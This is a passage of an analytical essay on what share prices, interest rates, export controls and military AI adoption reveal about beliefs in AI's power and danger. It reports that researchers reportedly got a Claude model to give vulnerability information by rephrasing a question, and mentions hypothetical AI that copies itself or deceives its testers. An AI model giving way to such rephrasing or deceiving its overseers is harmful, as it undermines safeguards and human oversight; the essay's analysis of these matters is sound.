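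A company may also spend because it fears falling behind a competitor. Suppose a company worth $3 trillion thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will remake its industry. If missing the change would destroy the company, its expected loss from staying out is 10% of $3 trillion, or $300 billion. It could reasonably spend nearly that much on AI while thinking there is a 90% chance that AI will be an ordinary product. Amodei mentioned a milder form of this pressure when he said that a shortage of capacity could send Anthropic's customers to its competitors.

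So heavy spending is good evidence that a company takes the possibility of very powerful AI seriously. It is weaker evidence that the company thinks such AI is likely, and it provides little evidence of how soon the company expects it.

### Why frightened people buy AI shares

There is some reason to think that a person certain of an AI catastrophe would not pay to bring it about, but few people in the industry are certain. Someone who puts the risk at 10% expects to survive, and may still think that building AI is worth it.

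The claim is even weaker for outside investors. Suppose an investor is choosing between two investments that cost the same today. If humanity survives, AI shares will be worth $300 in ten years and railway shares $200. The investor thinks there is a 20% chance of extinction before then, which would make both worthless. The expected values fall to $240 and $160, so AI shares are still worth one and a half times as much. At a 60% chance, the values would be $120 and $80, and the investor would still choose AI shares.

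*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) shows more generally that the price ratio of any two assets that pay on the same date depends only on what investors expect in futures where money still matters. A risk that wipes out the value of every asset therefore does not affect this ratio. The risk would matter if buying the shares made extinction more likely, but one shareholder among millions can reasonably ignore that effect.

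In November 2026 investors bought Anthropic's shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). That is about 22 times its annualized revenue. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments*, 2026). Some buyers presumably thought Amodei was wrong about the risk of catastrophe, but others may have agreed with him and bought anyway. The price doesn't show how many there were of each.

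A few investors may even have bought AI shares because they were afraid of AI. A worker who thinks AI will destroy her profession could buy them as insurance, since they should do well if AI takes her job. The economist Andrew Chen explores this sort of motive in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026). As Andrews and Farboodi summarize it, Chen argues that investors' wish to protect themselves from an AI disaster is one reason AI progress might raise share prices. If so, share prices could rise because investors have become more afraid. The insurance works only if the worker survives and the company still pays its shareholders, so it can't protect anyone against extinction.

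Fear of extinction should, however, affect the choice between saving and spending. People who expect extinction have less reason to invest in anything, because nobody can enjoy savings afterward. To look for this fear, an observer needs a price that depends on how much people want to save, such as the interest rate.

### How hope and fear raise the same interest rate

Besides his work on bets and beliefs, Frank Ramsey studied how much a society should save. Economists named a rule about interest rates after him, and Chow and colleagues apply it to AI. They include the risk of extinction in the term for impatience. Written separately, it gives

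*r* = *ρ* + *h* + *θg*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. Impatience, *ρ*, is how much less people value something merely because it comes a year later. The hazard, *h*, is the chance of extinction in a given year. The last term is the growth rate of consumption, *g*, multiplied by *θ*, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Economists often call *θ* risk aversion, because someone for whom extra dollars lose value quickly also dislikes gambling with them.

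Each term is a reason a lender wants interest. Suppose *ρ* is 1%, *θ* is 2 and people expect their consumption to grow by 2% a year. A lender wants 1% for waiting. She also expects to be richer next year, when an extra dollar will be worth about 4% less to her (*θ* times 2%), so she wants another 4%. That makes the interest rate 5%. If she also thinks there is a 2% chance that nobody will be alive next year to spend the repayment, she wants 2% more.

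| What people expect | Impatience *ρ* | Extinction hazard *h* | Growth *g* | Interest rate *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 1% | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| AI raises growth | 1% | 0% | 3% | 7% |
| AI threatens extinction | 1% | 2% | 2% | 7% |
| Some of each | 1% | 1% | 2.5% | 7% |

A 2% annual risk of extinction adds up to a 45% chance within 30 years. People who expected that risk would lend at 7%, and so would people who instead expected 3% growth. An observer who saw the interest rate rise from 5% to 7% could conclude that people had begun to expect something important from AI, but not whether they expected growth or a risk of extinction. The rise is equally likely in either case, so its ratio in the likelihood test is exactly 1.

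A low rate can still be evidence against both beliefs. In the online post that became their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates at horizons of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly wrong about it. In their example, with *ρ* at 1% and *θ* at 1, raising growth from 1% to 30% raises the interest rate from 2% to 31%.

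To check that growth matters in practice, Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, which show real interest rates fairly directly because their payments rise with prices. They also used professional forecasts of inflation and growth from 89 countries. Higher expected growth went with higher real rates, and higher real rates were followed by faster growth.

### Where the formula breaks down

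Whether hope and fear about AI affect interest rates in the same way depends on the model. If people aren't sure what AI will do, they may save more as a precaution, which lowers the interest rate. In Chow and colleagues' version of the formula for uncertain growth, the size of this effect depends on the variance of growth, which is the square of its typical spread around the average. With *θ* at 2 and a typical spread of 10 percentage points, uncertainty lowers the interest rate by 2 percentage points, which would cancel the effect of raising expected growth from 2% to 3%.

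People may also value extra money just as much after growth makes them richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues discuss one version of the problem. If AI keeps inventing new things to buy, such as drugs that add decades of healthy life, even very rich people may want more money, so they would have no reason to save less now. The same is true if people care only about being richer than their neighbors and AI makes everyone richer together.

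In both cases, extinction risk would still raise the interest rate but growth would not, so a large rise would be evidence of fear. An observer who knew enough about what people want could therefore sometimes use interest rates to tell the two beliefs apart. But nobody has that knowledge with much confidence, and the opposite mistake would be easy to make.

Another objection is that investors who foresee doom cannot profit from it, so their fear may never affect prices. If the interest rate rises from 5% to 7%, the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years falls by 43%. An investor who thinks everyone else is ignoring a 2% hazard could bet on that fall, but would benefit only if other investors became afraid while there was still time to spend the winnings. The expert who won't bet on a disastrous election result has the same problem.

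Such a person could instead borrow heavily and spend the money now. But banks require regular repayments, and someone who thinks the risk is 2% a year still has, by their own estimate, a 98% chance of having to pay next year's bills. Most people in that position would probably change little about how they live, in case they survive.

The objection doesn't refute the formula, because the formula doesn't depend on anyone winning a bet. Interest rates would rise if many people each saved a little less. But the objection does mean that a few well-informed pessimists couldn't move rates much by themselves, so a low interest rate is poor evidence that nobody is afraid.

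### What happened to bonds when labs released new models

Andrews and Farboodi tried to infer investors' beliefs from how US government bond yields changed over a few weeks around major AI model releases. The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A bond's yield is the yearly return that a buyer gets at the current price. When investors want a bond more, its price rises and its yield falls.

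Yields fell around the release of new models, although the simple formula implies that they should have risen if the models made investors expect either faster growth or extinction. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities (the time until a bond pays out), and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. They began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers had already seen some of the models.

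Many other things happened in those three years, so the fall might have been a coincidence. Andrews and Farboodi used three tests to check.

- They replaced the real release dates with random dates from the same years, 5,000 times over, and counted how often random dates gave an equally large change.
- They kept the release dates and moved the bond data forward or backward by up to 199 trading days.
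- They ranked the releases by how much yields changed and by how much forecasts of AI progress changed, and checked whether the two rankings matched.

In a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, random dates gave a result this strong about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. Moving the data gave a result this strong 8% of the time. With 30 days on either side, the figures were 13% and 15%, which most economists would not treat as firm evidence.

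The results are stronger when the releases are split into good and bad news. Andrews and Farboodi did this using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. They counted a release as good news about the pace of progress if the typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around it, and as bad news if the forecast moved later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 good-news releases, and in the shorter window, random dates showed as large a fall less than 1% of the time. The 13 bad-news releases had no clear effect. In the ranking test, larger changes in forecasts also went with larger changes in yields, but only in the shorter window.

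Thirty events is a small sample, and some came close to other events that could have moved yields. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, collapsed four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude. When Andrews and Farboodi left out any one release, the results stayed similar. When they left out two or three, yields still fell around good news, but for some combinations the fall was no longer statistically significant. It seems fairly likely that investors were reacting to AI, but it is much harder to say what they were thinking.

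### Extinction and abundance look the same

In Andrews and Farboodi's main model, the fall in yields could mean either that investors lowered their expectations of yearly growth after each release, by an average of 0.049 percentage points, or that they thought the yearly chance of an extreme outcome had fallen by 0.098 percentage points. The second number is twice the first because, with *θ* at 2 in the formula above, a point of growth moves the interest rate twice as far as a point of hazard.

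Their "extreme outcome" covers both human extinction and a world so rich that everyone has all they want. A bondholder would value her bond the same way in either case, because a bond is worth what its payment will add to her life. After extinction she isn't there to spend the money, and in a world of unlimited abundance more money adds nothing because she can already have anything she wants. Suppose a bond will pay $100 in ten years, and investors come to believe there is a 20% chance that one of these outcomes will happen first. The bond's price falls by 20%, whichever outcome they have in mind.

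Bond prices therefore can't show whether investors became less afraid or less hopeful when yields fell, or even whether fear rose or fell. Suppose a new model made investors think extinction 0.1 percentage points more likely each year and expect 0.099 points less growth. The interest rate would rise by 0.1 points for the first reason and fall by 0.198 for the second. The net fall would be 0.098 points, exactly as in the study, although investors had become more afraid.

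Andrews and Farboodi could partly separate the two channels by comparing ordinary bonds with inflation-linked bonds that pay on the same date. A change in the chance of an extreme outcome would change both prices in the same proportion. But at long maturities, ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones, so changes in that chance can't fully explain the price movements. The evidence for this relative increase is only marginally significant, and it doesn't distinguish extinction from abundance.

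The risk of a disaster that leaves people alive but poor lowers interest rates, whereas the risk of extinction raises them. People want savings to live on after such a disaster, so they will accept a lower return on a safe bond. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that everyone's consumption will fall by half. With *θ* at 2, a dollar would be worth four times as much to people after the fall. On average, next year's dollar becomes about 3% more valuable, and the interest rate drops by about 3 points. A 1% annual chance of extinction would raise it by 1 point. Falling yields could therefore also mean that investors had become more afraid of an AI disaster that they expected to survive.

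### Who owns the gains from AI

The model treats all investors as one person with an average share of everything. Taken literally, it implies that the 30 releases together cut expected yearly growth by 1.47 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.93 points. Andrews and Farboodi accept that these numbers may seem surprisingly large and that some of the model's assumptions are implausible, and they discuss several alternatives.

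One comes from the economist Caleb Maresca, whose *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) points out that people don't own equal shares of the economy. Suppose AI makes the owners of AI companies much richer while other workers come to expect lower wages. If the workers hold most of the safe bonds, the interest rate depends on their prospects. In the formula, a worker who used to expect her consumption to grow by 2% a year and now expects 1.95% will accept an interest rate 0.1 points lower. That is about the size of the fall in the study, and it could happen even as the whole economy grew faster. On this reading, falling yields are compatible with strong belief in AI's power. They also show fear, but of losing income rather than of losing control of AI.

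The economist Ricardo Caballero reaches a similar result by looking at the rich, who save a larger share of what they have. If AI makes them richer, they may put more money into safe bonds and push yields down, even if nobody is worried. Howard Kung and colleagues suggest that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this, because the price of insurance against a US default did not change much around the releases.

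It is also unclear why good news about AI lowered yields while bad news did not raise them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't really bad. On a different Metaculus question, the estimated chance of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the bad-news releases and 1.3 points around the good-news ones.

### These are investors' beliefs

Bond prices are evidence of what people who buy and sell bonds believe, not of what AI labs or governments believe. Lab leaders may own some government bonds, but far too few to affect the price. In March 2026, it was still a puzzle why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth weren't showing up in interest rates. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the economists behind the interest-rate argument, discussed the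 question. The US government is the borrower in this market and pays whatever rate lenders ask, so the yield reflects lenders' expectations rather than the president's.

Share prices have the same limitation. Anyone who buys Anthropic's shares shows some confidence in its profits but gets very little say in what it builds. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, and a separate trust generally has the power to elect a majority of the board. The new shareholders therefore did not make the decision to commit $900.9 billion, and their willingness to pay $83 a share does not show whether the people who made it are afraid of AI.

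## What export controls show

Since October 2022, the US government has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Fear of China gaining a lead in AI would be reason enough to do this, so the controls don't show that Washington thinks AI is dangerous, though it may well think so.

### How a license rule works

Governments can restrict AI exports at four points: advanced chips, the machines used to make them, a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and remote access to a model that runs on its owner's computers. A reason to control weights is that anyone who has them can run a copy of the model and try to remove its safeguards.

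Most of these controls work through licenses. Suppose an American company wants to sell chips to a data center in Malaysia. It has to check how powerful the chips are, where they are going, who will use them and where the user's parent company is headquartered. If the controls cover the sale, it applies for a license to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Officials may review applications case by case or start from a "presumption of denial", which means they normally refuse.

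The headquarters test stops a Chinese company from getting chips through a subsidiary in another country. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters that they still need a license to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China.

### American chip rules since 2022

The first of the current rules dates from October 7, 2022. It covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chip-making equipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau revised the controls in 2023 and 2024. In January 2025, the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of some models.

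The Trump administration soon changed course, then changed it again. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that after protests from industry and allied governments, the administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In December, Trump announced that he would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chip if the US government received 25% of the revenue. A rule issued on January 15, 2026 put this into effect, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar or weaker chips.

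Chinese companies could not freely buy restricted chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries' data centers. In November the administration tightened the rules, and exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that supplies a large amount of compute to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units on the bureau's scale of processing performance. An H200-class chip scores below 21,000, so it takes more than 570 of them to reach the threshold.

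The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. It also formally abolishes the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

The government's stated reasons for the controls concern rivals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule, cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority". In November, the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warned that foreign powers could use advanced AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, improve conventional weapons, conduct cyber-espionage, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. A rival could do all of these things with AI that worked as intended.

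The November rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI throughout, but only because an executive order replaced one term with the other. The wording isn't evidence that officials expect AI to far exceed human ability.

### Why restricting AI does not imply fearing it

Governments restrict exports of many things that nobody expects to cause a catastrophe. China's draft control list of October 2026, for example, would add 23 AI technologies but also 12 for solar power, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Beijing presumably wants to restrict ways of making solar panels because they are valuable, and it could want to restrict AI for the same reason.

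Suppose a government that thinks AI is powerful but not dangerous would restrict chip sales to its main rival 90% of the time, and one that also thinks AI is dangerous would do so 95% of the time. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would be close together. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so an observer who began with even odds would, after seeing the restrictions, put the probability that the government thinks AI is dangerous at 51%.

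A better test is whether the government also limits the same capability at home, as Kennedy did when he locked American warheads as well as allied ones. The chip rules do not limit American companies, which can use as much compute as they can afford. The November rule exempts companies with American headquarters from the new license requirement in the five countries, as long as the sellers report the sales. Under the January rule, a sale to China must not delay any order from an American customer.

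This one-sidedness is to be expected if officials fear a rival's lead, but it is only weak evidence that they fear nothing else. The law behind these rules covers exports, so the bureau could not use it to cap what an American company trains at home. An observer has to look for domestic limits elsewhere in the government. Officials may also think AI is dangerous in careless hands and trust their own country's labs to be careful.

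Chinese companies may rent large amounts of compute for recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. This use is exempt because, the bureau says, it does not pose the same threat to national security. So the government wants to keep Chinese companies from training and running advanced models, not from having compute in general. It would want this under either P or PD.

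### What selling chips to a rival shows

Allowing chip sales, like restricting them, is limited evidence about whether a government fears AI. The January rule counts against some beliefs, but it is easy to infer too much from it.

Under the rule, Chinese customers may buy up to half as many chips of a given type as American customers have bought. If Americans have bought 100,000, Chinese customers can buy 50,000, a third of the combined total. An official who expected AI to decide a war within a few years would probably not agree to this for a quarter of the revenue. So the sales are some evidence against officials having an intense and immediate fear of China's lead.

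But they are compatible with a strong belief in AI's power. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". On this view, it is better for Chinese companies to depend on American chips than to buy from American companies' competitors. The rule also aims to keep China's computing capacity from exceeding that of the United States. An official could believe both that AI will transform the world and that controlled sales are the way for the United States to stay ahead.

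The sales fit less well with a fear of the technology itself. The seller must certify that exports to China will not divert factory capacity from American customers, so China's chips come on top of America's and add to the world's total compute. Two other conditions sound like safety measures but do not address whether the AI that buyers train will stay under control. An independent laboratory must test every shipment, but it checks only that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter says. Buyers must also screen their customers to keep out people who are not allowed to use the chips. Even so, an official worried about AI might approve the sales if he thought that chips of this class made little difference to the most dangerous models.

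The 25% payment is another motive, because a government that wanted the money could permit the sales whatever it believed about AI. The government appears to collect the payment as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China, according to *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

Different officials may also have made the two decisions. The Commerce Department published the November restrictions, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing them. The change between January and November may therefore show which officials had more influence, not that anyone changed their mind about AI.

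### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This brief White House ban is more revealing than the chip rules because it hurt an American company and its American customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict access to models.

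Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order gave no details of the security concern. The order applied to foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown.

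The reported trigger came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) summarizes press reports that Amazon researchers got Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and that Amazon took this finding to the White House. Anthropic said that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up only a few minor, known flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards).

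Dozens of security executives also objected, in a letter organized by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. They argued that any model built to write secure code will have this ability. Chris Wysopal, who signed the letter and cofounded the security company Veracode, added that taking the models offline hurts defenders as well as attackers, because companies use them to find flaws in their own code. He thought the government should have let Anthropic fix the problem.

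The order lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department lifted it on June 30 after a review of the security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026).

If the press reports are right, the order suggests that officials feared misuse. A jailbroken model does what its user wants, so the worry is about who is using it. The order also let Anthropic's American employees keep running both models, which would have made little sense if officials had been afraid of losing control of the models.

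The focus on foreigners is odd even if officials feared misuse, since an American criminal can use a jailbreak too. Officials may have worried mainly about foreign intelligence services, which would be closer to fear of a rival. Or export law may have been the quickest tool available. The government said so little publicly about its reasons that it is hard to choose between these explanations.

The administration also had a motive unrelated to danger, since it was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. If GPT-5.5 could do the same thing, as Anthropic says, it is suspicious that the order affected only Anthropic's models. But officials may have worried that the technique would unlock more serious abilities than those demonstrated, and that Anthropic's models had more of them. Overall, the order is moderate evidence that officials feared misuse.

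### China's draft list

China published its draft on October 16, 2026, and exporters had to start registering certain transfers the same day. Under the draft, companies could not export some AI technologies at all and would need a license for others. The journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, gives the technical thresholds. The core technology of a large model would need a license if the model meets any of three conditions:

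- its training took at least 10^26 computing operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights
- its abilities rank among the world's top ten

Separate thresholds apply to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. One covers systems that can break a job into a chain of 20 or more steps, and another covers systems in which at least 60 agents work together.

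The outright bans seem to have two purposes. Some would protect state secrets by blocking exports of high-performance agents built for defense, critical infrastructure or core government work, and of models trained on China's most sensitive data. Another would block exports of technology that uses AI to write and modify malicious software. China's commerce ministry said this technology could threaten the common security of humanity if non-state groups obtained it, which is direct evidence of a concern about misuse.

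*China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the ministry also said it wanted AI to stay "under human control". In the full set of answers, which China's state broadcaster 央视新闻 published as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a spokesperson said the controls would guard against technology getting out of control. But that sentence covers biomedicine and solar power as well as AI, so it may be a stock phrase. The spokesperson later called for countries to work together on the risk of losing control of AI in particular. That statement is harder to dismiss, though it didn't commit the ministry to anything.

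The exemptions are more revealing. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would not cover technology already made public in open-source releases or academic papers, and would not stop foreigners from using Chinese models through apps and websites. 荣's examples show the effect. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the world's top ten, but the controls would not apply to it because DeepSeek has published its weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is closed and has more than 2 trillion parameters, so the exporter would need a license before a foreign company could run its own copy.

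A government afraid of what foreigners might do with a powerful model should worry more about DeepSeek's, because anyone can download and alter it. A practical reason to exempt it is that nobody can recall a file already on thousands of computers. But the ministry also promises almost automatic licenses for new open-source releases, which it could still prevent. A company could therefore release a restricted model publicly more easily than sell a private copy to one foreign buyer.

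This makes more sense if Beijing's main concern is who owns Chinese technology. 荣 traces the draft partly to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese authorities ordered the parties to cancel the deal. The draft would restrict transfers of this kind.

AsiaOne also reports that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to seek their own versions. Building your own version makes more sense as a response to fear of a rival's lead than to fear of the technology.

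### Could controls be meant to buy time?

A defender of export controls could reply that a government frightened of AI should want one-sided rules. If the leading country slows down alone, its rival catches up. Holding the rival back first gives the leading country time to slow down and make its AI safe.

In January 2025 a senior American official put the US lead over China at 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025). Suppose the lead is 12 months and American labs need 9 months to solve a safety problem. If they pause development to solve it, their lead shrinks to 3 months. If export controls delay China by another 6 months, the labs can take the same pause and still be 9 months ahead.

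Gaining time for safety work is a coherent reason for a fearful government to restrict chips, so the chip rules alone cannot rule out fear. But the extra time helps only if somebody uses it for that work. A government that wanted only to win would impose the same controls and tell its labs to keep going at full speed. A fearful government would also require or encourage its own labs to use their lead for safety work. The January rule instead gives American buyers priority for chips, which helps them move faster.

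Controls might also be meant to keep weapons-related abilities from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Diffusion Rule is the best American evidence for this. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes a rule meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accepted certain safety and security measures. The rule's coverage of allies is weaker evidence of concern about non-state groups than it looks. According to Caixin's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), officials covered allies because exports to any country made it more likely that countries such as China would get the technology.

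The Diffusion Rule's treatment of model weights is also hard to explain by a fear of terrorists. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* notes that the controls excluded open-weight models, which a terrorist could download. The current rules are even harder to explain that way, because the new limit on remote access applies only to companies based in certain countries, and only above the equivalent of several hundred advanced chips. A small group that rented fifty chips would fall far below that threshold.

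The table shows how the main cases compare on features that would suggest fear of the technology itself.

| Feature | US chip rules, late 2026 | June 2026 order | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits use at home | No | Only for foreign nationals, though Anthropic shut out everyone | No |
| Covers friendly countries | Partly, to stop chips being passed on | Yes | Yes |
| Covers openly released models | No | Not applicable, since both models were closed | Exempts those already public and eases new releases |
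| Depends on how the AI behaves | No | Yes, if the reported jailbreak was the reason | Partly, through tests of ability |

One American plan came closer to what a government that feared AI might write. In March 2026, Bloomberg and other outlets reported that the Commerce Department had considered making licenses depend on how much computing power a company wanted to buy. According to a Fudan University analysis of the leaked plan, the lightest tier would have covered purchases of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Someone who fears the most capable models, whoever trains them, would want rules based on scale. But such rules could also keep large quantities of chips from reaching China, and the department withdrew the plan before issuing it.

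## What military use shows

A government that restricts AI exports may fear only what foreigners will do with the technology. When it gives AI to its own armed forces, it also has to decide how far it trusts the technology itself. People draw two very different lessons from that decision:

- Armed forces are adopting AI quickly, so they must think it is powerful.
- Nobody would hand weapons to something they thought they couldn't control, so armed forces must not think AI is dangerous.

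The first conclusion is probably right about the United States, but adoption alone is weak evidence for it, because armies also adopt ordinary tools such as spreadsheets. The second inference is much weaker, because armed forces have often relied on weapons they knew could go badly wrong, and the AI they use today is mostly not the kind people fear losing control of.

### Maven and the strike at Minab

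On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. American forces used the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the system helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

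One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. US officials have told reporters that American forces were involved, and press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its review by late November. The IBTimes UK headline *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) overstates AI's role, since the review reportedly cites outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, along with AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but Amodei didn't know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's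 CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

If the press reports are right, Minab was an accident, not a loss of control. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems mostly worked as programmed and that their users may have been unable to keep up. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. This doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each target, because many teams work at once and officers had probably prepared much of the list before the war. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says officers have very little time to make sure a target is legitimate. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the US military says humans make the final decisions, but that protects civilians only if those humans have the time and knowledge to overrule the software.

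Less than two weeks into the war, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, praised AI tools for helping leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". So commanders were willing to keep using AI after a terrible mistake. It may be more revealing that armed forces rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm in their AI tools, "so they don't get them", according to Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing such harm. Someone who feared these accidents would ask, so this suggests that officials gave little weight to accidents that kill foreign civilians. It doesn't suggest that they would be as relaxed about accidents that could kill Americans, or about AI that nobody could stop.

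### A command for drones

The Pentagon is also reorganizing around machines that can act with less human direction. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the armed forces' scattered drone programs under a single four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo, dated November 30, that sets a goal of opening the command by October 1, 2027. Officials planned to send Trump their choice of commander by January 7. Congress must authorize a command of this kind, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

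Creating a four-star command takes money, officers and political effort, so the plan is better evidence of a belief in AI's power than a software purchase would be. But the plan may reflect a belief in cheap drones more than in AI. The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with inexpensive weapons. Hegseth compared drones to the longbows an English army used to defeat a larger French force at Agincourt in 1415. A longbow gives its owner an advantage and has no goals of its own. If Hegseth thinks of drones that way, he has little reason to worry about losing control of them.

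### Today's systems and later ones

A drone that picks its own targets may hit a bus instead of a tank, but it can't copy itself to another computer or deceive the people who test it. Most people who fear losing control of AI are thinking of later systems that could do such things. A general might think that a targeting program has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a superintelligent military planner would have a one in five chance. She may use the targeting program and still want to ban the planner, so someone who sees her use the program learns almost nothing about her view of the planner.

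The Pentagon has gone further than this general by committing itself to models that don't exist yet. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, adopted a strategy to become an "AI-first" fighting force. In it, Hegseth orders officials to arrange for the newest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. An official who expected some future model to be uncontrollable would have good reason to leave himself more time. The order is therefore some evidence that Hegseth doesn't expect this, and better evidence than anything that happened with Maven. But the evidence is modest, because he can change the order whenever he likes and may be relying on the companies to test their models before release.

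Hegseth also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means getting an AI system to act as its developers or users intend, so he accepts that this can fail and thinks being slow would be worse. The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and under it, officials are to weigh risks as if the country were at war. According to Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, the Pentagon measures success by how fast it adopts AI, not by how well the AI works. That is a little unfair, because Hegseth also asks for measures of how much AI helps missions, though not of how often it goes wrong.

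A leader who thought AI was very dangerous could still write Hegseth's sentence if he thought losing to China would be worse, as in the Preemption part of Roussel and colleagues' model, so the sentence doesn't show that Hegseth has no fear of AI. "Imperfect alignment" may also refer to something minor, such as a model that refuses a soldier's request. The strategy seems more likely to come from P than from PD, but not by a large factor.

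### Why armed forces accept more danger

In the 1960s the US Air Force kept bombers carrying hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. In 1966 one collided with a tanker over Palomares, Spain, and the accident scattered plutonium across farmland. The Air Force continued the flights until another bomber crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. It knew that hydrogen bombs were dangerous, but thought that keeping the bombers on the ground was more dangerous.

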